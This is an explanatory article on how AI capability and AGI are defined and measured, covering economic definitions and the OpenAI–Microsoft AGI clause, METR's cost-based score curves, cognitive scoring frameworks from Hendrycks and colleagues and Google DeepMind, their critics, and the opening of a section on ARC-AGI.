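# How AI capability is defined and measured: work done per dollar and human-like cognitive performance

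## What a measure of AI capability has to state

AI capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions, as distinct from what it tends to do in ordinary use or how widely people have adopted it. Researchers and companies mainly define capability either by the useful work a system does for a given cost or by how closely its mental abilities match a person's. They also use both approaches to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most mental abilities or most valuable work, depending on the definition. The same system can rate high by one approach and low by the other.

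Tests of AI capability usually measure a model together with the software around it. A model is the trained program that reads text and continues it token by token. A token is a word or part of a word, and developers usually price the use of their models by the token. Engineers build a harness, sometimes called a scaffold, around the model. This software gives the model tools such as a web browser, files for notes, and the chance to try again after a failure. The model and harness together make an agent. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. To interpret the scores, they often add a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks.

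### Two families of definition

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recounts in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2024 web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses looser wording, describing AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which is closer to the cognitive family of definitions.

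*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit definition in that second family. It requires an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", divides the adult's mind into ten abilities, and scores the AI on each with tasks adapted from human psychological tests. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked less formally for a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", as quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). *A Definition of AGI* states that its definition concerns "human-level AI" and that its score does not directly predict automation. It uses a separate term, Replacement AI, for a system that does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks.

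Suppose a system does all of a clerk's tasks for a hundredth of the clerk's wage but remembers nothing it learned the day before. It has matched the clerk under the economic definition, and if similar systems did the same across most paid work, they would together amount to AGI. But it falls short of the cognitive definition, however cheap it becomes. Hendrycks and colleagues give long-term memory storage 10 points out of 100, so this system can score at most 90, and they write that a system with 90 points and no such memory would be severely limited by a form of "amnesia". They gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, zero for memory storage and 57 overall.

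An economic measure counts the amnesia as a cost. Suppose the clerk earns $200 a day and the system costs $2. If a supervisor on $40 an hour spends a quarter of an hour each morning telling the system what happened the day before, the total rises to $12, still only 6 percent of the wage. But the briefing takes longer when the work builds on weeks of accumulated knowledge. Practitioners commonly make up for the missing memory by giving the model a long record to reread, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this fails to scale to tasks with days or weeks of context. On such jobs, the system may well be deficient by both kinds of measure.

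The two measures also give different results for a system that has every ability of an educated adult but costs more per hour than the adult does. It would pass the cognitive test but replace hardly anyone. Whether it would meet OpenAI's definition is unclear, because the charter doesn't mention cost. Some expert surveys do, asking when unaided machines will accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a wording cited in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026).

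Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI by what counts as an achievement under each, then tests against them the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under the psychological definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, and it could not be settled under the economic definitions without evidence that the systems had replaced labour. Aguilera Briones alone selected the definitions and did the scoring, so the exercise is better read as an illustration than as a finding. Still, it lends plausibility to the paper's main argument that more evidence about what systems can do will not by itself end the disagreement.

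*AI Must Embrace Specialization* criticizes the economic definition for covering only tasks with a market value, which makes it too narrow to be called "general", and Hassabis's for leaving out physical tasks such as locomotion. A more practical difficulty is deciding which humans to compare AI with. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's wording could refer to the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over all humanity. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that people differ in education and in the tools they have, that no agreed set of tasks exists, and that nobody has fixed the resources either side may use. It concludes that "human-level" cannot serve as a theoretical definition at all. This seems too strong a conclusion for measurement, since an evaluator can, and must, state the group, the tasks and the resources.

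### A definition in a contract

For some years, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so a good deal of money depended on what AGI meant. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, remarks that such an agreement needs a more concrete definition than the charter's single sentence. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to those documents, a 2023 agreement between the companies provided that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so the figure rests on The Information's account of the documents.

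The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the same report as requiring the systems to outperform people at most commercially valuable work as well as meet the profit condition, so that condition did not simply replace the charter's language. OpenAI could also meet the profit condition before earning the money. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* describes a provision for "Sufficient AGI", under which OpenAI's board could determine that its AI was capable of producing the profits, using a method that Microsoft had to approve.

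In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new procedure in which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The company would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel had done so. The terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April left the panel without a purpose. Microsoft now holds a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to it continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention the AGI clause. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that it is gone. According to Quartz (2026), Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI to know what the two companies owe each other.

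The profit threshold was a poor measure of capability because profit can differ widely from capability. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent. Competition could also push the price of a very capable system so low that its owner never made $100 billion. Neither point much weakens the charter's own definition, since an iPhone does not outperform people at most paid work.

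Psychologists distinguish two kinds of validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures, and criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts some outcome outside the test, such as output at work. Cognitive measures of AI depend mostly on construct validity, and economic measures depend mostly on criterion validity. An exam can have both kinds of validity when people take it and neither when machines do. Mitchell writes in Scientific American that a machine that gets the same score as a person on the bar exam or a similar test may not be able to do what that person can.

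### The score curve

Even a valid test doesn't by itself specify how much the system may spend on it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, addressed this in a July 2026 note that derives a range of capability measures from the score curve. The curve s(x) gives the score an agent reaches when it spends an amount x of money, time or tokens on a task. A person has a score curve too, and money is the natural unit for showing people and agents on the same chart because they need a common scale. The score may be a quantity such as how much faster a program runs, the share of tasks completed, or the probability of completing a single task.

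When a system's score barely changes with its budget, the score alone is enough, provided the budget was reasonable. Many systems' scores depend more heavily on the budget, and readers learn very little from such a score if the budget isn't reported. METR quotes a study by Kapoor and colleagues on AlphaCode, a programming system whose success rate rose from close to 0 percent on a first attempt to over 15 percent with 1,000 retries and over 30 percent with a million.

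Which of two agents ranks higher can also depend on the budget. Suppose agent A completes 60 percent of its tasks with a budget of $1 per task and 65 percent with $10, while agent B completes 40 percent with $1 and 85 percent with $10. An evaluator who allows $1 correctly reports that A is better by 20 points, and one who allows $10 correctly reports that B is better by 20 points. METR says researchers in many studies have claimed, roughly, that each tenfold increase in spending adds a constant number of points. If that holds here, with gains of 5 points for A and 45 for B, the agents draw level at 62.5 percent when the budget is about $3.16 per task. Two measurements per agent can't confirm that pattern, so a careful evaluator would also test at several budgets in between.

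### Four kinds of number

For most purposes, METR's measures reduce to four kinds. Two more assumptions are enough to calculate all four for agents A and B. The first is that a skilled person paid $50 an hour completes 40 percent of the same tasks after working one hour on each, 60 percent after three hours, 65 percent after four and 85 percent after ten. The second is that a completed task is worth a fixed sum to the buyer, a failed one is worth nothing, and the buyer choosing between the agents has only two possible budgets, $1 and $10.

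| Kind of number | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a budget of $1 | 60% | 40% |
| Score at a budget of $10 | 65% | 85% |
| Cost of a 60% score | $1 | about $2.80 |
| Cost of a 65% score | $10 | about $3.60 |
| Human effort for the same score, agent's budget $1 | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Human effort for the same score, agent's budget $10 | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Best value net of cost, success worth $20 | $11 | $7 |
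| Best value net of cost, success worth $100 | $59 | $75 |

Most benchmark results give the score at a fixed budget. Some evaluators raise the budget until more spending stops improving the score, then report that score. This works only if the score levels off, and B's may still be rising at $10. Other evaluators deliberately limit the budget. METR cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which capped agents at 2.5 million tokens in one set of tests because success rates without the cap were too high for its calculation. This problem is called saturation, and it occurs when the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them.

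Cost at a fixed score is the least spending that reaches a target score. It suits the study of falling prices. It has no finite value for an agent that cannot reach the target, and it can be misleading near an agent's limit. For a target of 80 percent, B needs about $7.70, while A's line, extrapolated far beyond the data, gives $10,000, which is too unreliable to quote. METR adds that newer models seem to gain most at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. Tracking the cost of reaching one old target would not show that progress.

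The human effort needed to reach the same score is easier for outsiders to understand. To find it, one takes the agent's score at its budget and uses the human curve to see how long a person would need to match it. According to METR, this figure would also predict an agent's performance on a new task before any test was run, if it were stable across tasks. METR's own time horizon is a similar measure based on passing or failing. The method fails when an agent scores higher than people can at any expense, because no amount of human time then corresponds to the score. A ratio of costs can still be calculated in that case, as long as both can reach some common score. At 85 percent, for example, the person costs $500 and B costs $10, a ratio of fifty to one.

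Value net of cost requires the most assumptions and comes closest to a buyer's decision. In its general form, the evaluator chooses a function that trades score against spending, and each agent works at the budget that maximizes it. In the example, a task worth V dollars yields 0.6V − 1 from A at $1 and 0.85V − 10 from B at $10. These are equal when V is $36, so A is the better choice for tasks worth less than that and B for tasks worth more. This calculation treats every percentage point as equally valuable, which is often wrong. METR notes that going from 95 to 100 percent reliability can be worth far more than going from 40 to 45, and a buyer who values reliability this way will switch to B at a lower V.

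METR also describes a version in which the value is what a person would be paid to get the same score, minus what the agent spent. By this measure, A saves at most $190 per task and B at most $490. This assumes that the buyer would otherwise have paid a person for that score, which many buyers would not have done.

### What counts as cost

The results in the table depend on what the evaluator counts as spending. The narrowest count includes only the tokens used in the scored run. But an agent that succeeds on its third try has also used tokens on two failures, and a cost formula has to spread these over the successes. Human review is easy to leave out and can cost more than everything else combined. Suppose a person paid $50 an hour spends twelve minutes checking each result from A or B. That adds $10 a task, so A at its lower budget costs $11 and B at its higher one costs $20, and a tenfold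 difference in price shrinks to less than twofold. B still becomes the better choice when a completed task is worth more than $36, because review adds the same amount to both. But the value below which neither agent is worth using rises from $1.67 to $18.33.

Experiments are the other large expense. An agent that tries to make a program faster has to run the program to find out whether a change helped, and the computer time may cost more than the tokens. METR says that spending should ideally include all such costs, for the person as well as the agent.

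A measure also has to state its budget rules. A person with a week for a task starts it differently from a person with a day, so METR advises evaluators to tell both people and agents their budget and the scoring rule in advance. An agent's score one dollar into a ten-dollar run may therefore differ from the score it would get if it had been told it had only one dollar. Evaluators also differ in whether they allow the same amount for every task or let the harness spend less on easy tasks and more on hard ones. Two laboratories could therefore report the same average cost for the same model but different curves of score against cost.

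## Scoring AI against a map of human mental abilities

Anyone who defines AGI by mental ability has to decide which abilities count, how to test each one and which people to compare the machine with. Hendrycks and colleagues published a detailed proposal in October 2025, and Google DeepMind published another in March 2026. Both started from research on people.

### The case for a human reference

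Hendrycks and colleagues start from the fact that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Psychologists have studied human intelligence for more than a century and have built tests that separate one ability from another. This matters because different abilities can produce the same right answer. A student may solve a geometry problem by reasoning or by remembering a similar one. It is harder to tell which ability an AI model used, because its training data may have included both the problem and its solution.

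Testing abilities separately also helps to explain failures. Suppose an agent botches a week of bookkeeping. It may have misread a table, lost track of an instruction or planned the work badly, and you can't tell which from the bad accounts alone. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which sets out DeepMind's framework, treats cognitive tests and trials in real workflows as complementary. Cognitive tests help developers explain failures and improve the model, while workflow trials help firms decide whether to deploy it and economists predict its effects.

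Human abilities also make a steady target because they change little in adults between one model release and the next. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI, by contrast, shift whenever a machine masters something people once thought required human intellect. People have also arranged their work and tools around their own abilities, so a machine that lacks one of these will probably fail at something most people can do. Burnell and colleagues offer this last point as a hypothesis and say that researchers still need to establish how each ability relates to practical performance. Until someone does, the human map is most useful for finding weaknesses that might otherwise be overlooked.

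### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Hendrycks and colleagues took their map from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, which psychologists derived from correlations among people's scores on mental tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, but scores on some tests are more closely correlated than this general tendency would predict. Someone who is good at repeating digits backwards, for example, will usually be good at reordering a list of words from memory. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a smaller set of quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations among many tests.

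CHC arranges these factors in three layers, with general intelligence, written *g*, at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and below those are dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction or spatial scanning. By the 2000s, test makers had used CHC to revise almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-on-one. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Canivez and Youngstrom that challenges the theory on empirical and clinical grounds.

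To score AI, Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each and divided each domain's points among narrower abilities. They weighted the domains equally to favour breadth. A person tries the model on tasks of each kind and judges whether it can do them. The method has no fixed dataset, so developers have less chance to train a model on the answers, and graders can adopt better tests as they appear. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the method loses some precision as a result, because different graders may arrive at different scores.

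| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the constant that makes an integral equal 1 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
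| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the main conflict in a film seen last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the flat shape that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
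| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, and 12 of them came from sight and hearing: 4 for vision, 6 for hearing, and 2 for working memory with images or across the senses. Hendrycks and colleagues report that GPT-4 could neither perceive images nor process sound. Another 13 points came from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning. Within reasoning, GPT-5 was still weak at induction, where it got 2 of 4 points, and adaptation, where it got none. The example for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which the examinee has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone.

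The domain totals hide similar gaps. In hearing, GPT-5 got all 4 points for transcribing speech and none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. In vision, it got half the points for perception and most of those for generating images, but none for visual reasoning, which includes rotating a shape mentally. Both models earned their 3 points for speed by reading, writing and calculating quickly, and failed the other seven speed tests, several of which require sight or hearing.

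In memory retrieval, both models got 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations, or invented facts. One test question is about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place. Developers often reduce hallucinations by connecting a model to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength makes up for a weakness. In their view, it hides the model's unreliable access to what it has learned and its lack of any memory for new experiences.

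In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the framework still listed only these two models, and nobody appears to have published scores for 2026 models. The 57 percent therefore describes a system more than a year old. When Hendrycks and colleagues published the framework, they thought a score of 100 was unlikely within the next year. That year is almost over, and no one can check the prediction by their measure without newer scores.

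### When an average hides a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine whose weakest component limits its power. But their total score is an arithmetic mean, so a high score on any ability can make up for a low score on another. They acknowledge this problem and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead proposes a different way to average the scores.

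The generalised mean of ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, with an exponent p, is

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

The generalized mean is found by raising each score to the power p, averaging the results and raising that average to the power 1/p. The lower p is, the more one weak ability pulls down the result. At p = 1 the result is the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls further it approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

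The table shows the formula's result for nine scores of 90 and one of 1, along with Fourati's results for the two models. Fourati's results use a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues published.

| Exponent p | Nine scores of 90 and one of 1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 81.1 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 74.6 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 57.4 | 0 | 16 |
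| −0.5 | 26.3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 9.1 | 0 | 0 |

The harmonic mean also gives the average speed of a journey. A driver who covers nine stretches of road at 90 kilometres an hour and a tenth stretch of the same length at 1 kilometre an hour averages 9.1 kilometres an hour. This would be the right mean if every job used each ability in turn, and each ability set the speed of its own stage. The arithmetic mean would suit work in which abilities can freely substitute for one another. Most real work presumably falls somewhere between the two, and neither paper measures where.

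Fourati averages the results over all exponents from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. GPT-5 then scores 24 percent and GPT-4 scores 7 percent. Fourati calls this a measure of coherence, because it is high only when a system is competent in every domain. A system with full marks in nine domains and no long-term memory would score about 38 percent, compared with 90 percent under the original method.

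A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, however high the other nine scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one-millionth of the full score. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 percent depends on that choice, and a floor of one-billionth would have halved it. The overall figure of 24 percent is less sensitive, staying above 20 percent even as the floor approaches zero.

But the overall figure changes sharply when an ability rises from zero to just above zero. The published domain scores give GPT-5 a coherence of about 23 percent. If GPT-5 earned just 1 percent of the marks for memory storage, its coherence would be about 36 percent, while its arithmetic mean would rise by only a tenth of a point. A system that retains one thing in a hundred is hardly more useful than one that retains nothing, so the 13-point jump is also misleading.

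Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that 24 percent is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 percent. This is weak evidence, because percentages on tests of different difficulty aren't comparable. The weights affect the total less than the type of mean does. Doubling the weight of memory storage would lower GPT-5's original score from 57 to 51, and leaving out speed would raise it to 60, but switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowers it by about 40 points. Because the total depends so much on the formula, the ten separate scores are a better guide to GPT-5's abilities than any total.

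### Google DeepMind's percentile profiles

DeepMind's earlier framework, Levels of AGI (2023), described stages on the way to general intelligence using percentiles of human performance. It required a system to be both highly capable and able to do a wide range of things, but left open how to determine which stage a given system has reached. Burnell and colleagues address that question. They criticise earlier attempts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with people.

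Their framework has ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation of outputs such as speech or computer commands, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and holding back impulses. The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. The list excludes speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to record it for every faculty.

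An evaluator first gives the system a variety of tasks that target each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning that developers have never seen them and so cannot have trained a model on them. An independent party should audit the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluator calculates the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty, so a system at the 70th percentile for reasoning did better than 70 percent of the sample.

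Percentiles need no agreed weights, but they depend on how much people differ. Suppose people's scores on an attention test follow a bell curve with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 2. A score of 79 is at the 31st percentile, and a score of 81 is at the 69th. On a test with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, going from 59 to 61 moves a system only from the 47th percentile to the 53rd. When nearly everyone performs equally well, a trivial lapse can make a system look severely impaired. Burnell and colleagues also warn that a system's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task, and they want every profile to show this uncertainty.

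They write that a system whose profile falls below the human median in any faculty would probably struggle in some real situations, and that one above the median in all ten would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. The second condition is more demanding than that description suggests, because few people are above the median in everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one in eleven.

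Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, with their built-in tools, rather than models alone. Companies often don't disclose how their products work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and testing the model alone would not show how the product performs in use. But a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software and tools around it, much as a calculator can raise a person's test score without making them more intelligent. Tools can also defeat the purpose of a test. If a system searches the internet for facts about a historical event, the test measures its search ability instead of its memory. Each test therefore needs its own rules on tools, and the human sample must follow the same rules.

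The same product could easily score differently under the two frameworks. Suppose an agent keeps notes in a file and rereads them every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as only a workaround for a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues deliberately ignore how a system stores information and measure only how well it keeps track of it over time, so the agent might reach a respectable percentile for memory under their framework, at least on tasks where notes are enough.

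DeepMind lacked good tests for several mental abilities, so it ran a contest with Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a post on Google's blog, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for new benchmarks of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries were open from 17 March to 16 April. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) is one entrant's account of a benchmark for executive functions.

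*AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, published on the trade site nocode.tech, reports that the results came out on 1 June and that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a benchmark of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also relays complaints from the forum Hacker News that an AI had produced another winning entry. The accusation deserves little weight because the article is an opinion piece that neither names the entry nor offers evidence.

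The profiles that Burnell and colleagues published describe hypothetical systems. Profiling a real system would require new benchmarks and human baselines for all ten faculties, and the contest covered five of them. It is unclear whether anyone has published a profile of a real system since.

### Whether a map of people fits machines

CHC describes how people differ from one another, so it can leave out abilities that every mind needs. If all adults had some ability to the same degree, factor analysis could not detect it, because it would cause no differences in test scores. Psychologists also take some abilities for granted when they test people. Almost everyone remembers in the afternoon what they did in the morning, so psychologists who test memory assume that a person can remember and measure how well, but that assumption doesn't hold for GPT-5.

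GPT-5's profile suggests that abilities are related differently in machines than in people. Human abilities are correlated, so a strong result on one test predicts fairly good results on others. A person with full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage would be a rare neurological case, but both AI models tested so far scored zero on memory storage, regardless of their mathematics scores. Fourati argues against the arithmetic mean partly because human abilities depend on one another, and this argument is weaker if machines can have one ability without the others.

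Researchers can also look for patterns across many AI models instead of many people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one by Ilić and Gignac and one by Ren and colleagues, which found that a variety of AI capabilities correlated strongly with the amount of computation used in training. This pattern could look like a general factor, but it might arise simply because some models had bigger training runs than others, which would not be evidence of a human-like structure.

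It is therefore unproven that the human structure applies to machines, and for long-term memory it looks doubtful. This weakens the claim that a human test measures the same thing in a machine more than it weakens the use of the map as a checklist. If a machine's performance on one ability is a poor predictor of its performance on others, an evaluator needs more separate tests for it than for a person. Burnell and colleagues expect that some aspects of human cognition will be irrelevant to machines, and they note that machines already have abilities that humans lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with laser pulses.

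The domains also overlap. Sight and hearing each have their own domain and count again in working memory, where 8 of the 10 points depend on images, sounds or combining the senses. A text-only system therefore loses 28 points, not counting any it loses on the speed tests. An educated adult who was born deaf would also lose many of the hearing points, yet no one would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues remark that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

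### The choice of people

Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every area in the tests. Such a person is much rarer than the fairly ordinary graduate that the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. The example questions are in English and often assume American schooling, asking about the president of the United States and the civil rights movement. The researchers acknowledge that the tests are not culturally neutral.

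Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They want to capture the full range of human ability, but also to learn how systems will cope with real situations, which often require knowledge that people acquire as adults and through formal schooling.

Changing the baseline can change a result considerably. If adults with upper secondary education averaged half a standard deviation above all adults on a reasoning test, with the same spread of scores, a system at the median of all adults would be at the 31st percentile of DeepMind's sample. The same system would be at the 2nd percentile of specialists who averaged two standard deviations above the general public. A "representative" sample also depends on the choice of country and generation, since the share of adults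 who have finished secondary school varies a good deal with both.

The right baseline depends on the question. Testing whether AI has the mental abilities of an ordinary adult requires a broad sample of people, and DeepMind's comes closest. An employer who wants to know whether a system can do an accountant's job needs to see it compared with accountants, as tests made of professional work do.

### The case against human-like generality

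In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues reject human ability as a reference point altogether, arguing that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. They write that people call it general because an educated adult can do many kinds of things, or because humanity as a whole can learn to specialise in anything. In both cases, people define generality by what humans can do and then find that humans have it.

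By one account, people think their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive the tasks that are beyond them. Evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, so walking seems easy to us and chess seems hard, while for computers roughly the reverse is true. The average educated adult plays chess far worse than a grandmaster, and even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player of all time, is weak compared with the best computers. A program that beats him is not particularly difficult to write.

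DeepMind's Hassabis objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. In their view, the brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealised mathematical computer, and could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and argue that it wouldn't matter if it were true, because real people have limited time, memory and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

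Both sides have a point, because they mean different things by "general". Hassabis describes what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, and Goldfeder and colleagues describe what people do with the resources they have. The second sense is more relevant to testing AI, since every test has limited time and money. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't need people to be general in either sense. Their score measures how closely a machine matches an educated adult, and it would mean the same thing under another name. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are quarrelling over a word, and answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, since a field that aims to copy people may neglect useful things people cannot do.

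They would replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They prefer adaptation to ready-made skill because resources are finite, and they argue that a system that spreads its energy over every possible task will lose to one that concentrates on a few. Their example is AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting protein structures because its makers designed it for that task alone.

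Learning speed is worth measuring, and a list of fixed skills can miss it. But the new definition has some of the same faults that the paper criticizes in others. The paper rejects OpenAI's definition because an evaluator would have to benchmark an ever-growing set of tasks, but "any task humans can do" covers more tasks than most paid work does. It says the extra tasks must have utility but doesn't define utility. The evaluator also still needs a human baseline, since the system has to exceed humans. The paper doesn't specify what a system may know before it starts learning, or whether speed is measured in hours, examples or dollars. ARC-AGI comes closer to a working test of this kind.

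The two approaches differ more on the ultimate goal than on current weaknesses. A system without long-term memory would also do badly by Goldfeder and colleagues' standard, because it would have to relearn each new skill the next day.

### Claims that AI has already reached human level

In a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) say that it does. Their central claim is that "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous). They argue that this conclusion is straightforward once people make fair comparisons and avoid a bias towards the human way of doing things.

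As evidence, Chen and colleagues first cite the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and decides whether the other party is a person or a machine. They report that in March 2025 judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did with actual humans. They add that language models have performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, worked with leading mathematicians to prove theorems, produced scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed, and solved problems from PhD exams.

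Nearly all of this evidence comes from domains where Hendrycks and colleagues also found little missing. GPT-5 scored 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning. None of the achievements shows that a system can store new experiences. Two people could accept every item on the list and the score of 57, and disagree only about whether general intelligence requires the other abilities of an educated adult. A person with severe amnesia can still be highly intelligent in conversation, which favours Chen and colleagues, but would struggle to hold most jobs without help, which favours Hendrycks and colleagues.

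*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is the long version of a reply that Marcus wrote for Nature with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that success on benchmarks is poor evidence of it because developers increasingly train systems on the benchmarks themselves or on similar material. Programs have also passed Turing tests by exploiting conversational tricks and gullible judges. They cite research on medical AI in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing, yet became unstable after minor changes to the questions. A model that doesn't need that information to answer correctly is probably relying on something other than medical reasoning.

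Their economic evidence is less persuasive. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. Both date from 2025 and depend on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as what it can do.

Marcus and his co-authors also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In one study they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their ratings often agreed, which concealed a difference in how they handled uncertainty. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people often became less confident or declined to judge, while the models tended to give firm verdicts even if the text they were given stated that the facts were uncertain.

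Evaluators can test for a difference of that kind, which is why DeepMind's framework includes metacognition. But the three authors go further and say that similar behaviour alone gives no insight into whether the underlying processes support general intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the framework Marcus co-authored with Hendrycks and colleagues, which scores a system entirely on what it can do. If the argument is taken strictly, even a score of 100 could not establish that a system was AGI. The complaint about gamed benchmarks is easier to answer, because evaluators can set tasks that no model has seen before.

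## ARC-AGI: how efficiently a system learns new tasks

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks that use puzzles and games meant to be new to the test-taker. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, created the first in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, who ask which abilities a system already has, Chollet asks how much a system needs to see before it can do something new.

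### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to judging machines by their skill at particular tasks such as board games. A person who plays chess well must be intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and learning it takes a general ability. But a machine's developers can instead program in what they know about the game or, if they have enough computing power, train the machine on practically unlimited examples. In Chollet's terms, they can "buy" as much skill as they like, and the score then doesn't show how badly the machine might do at anything else.

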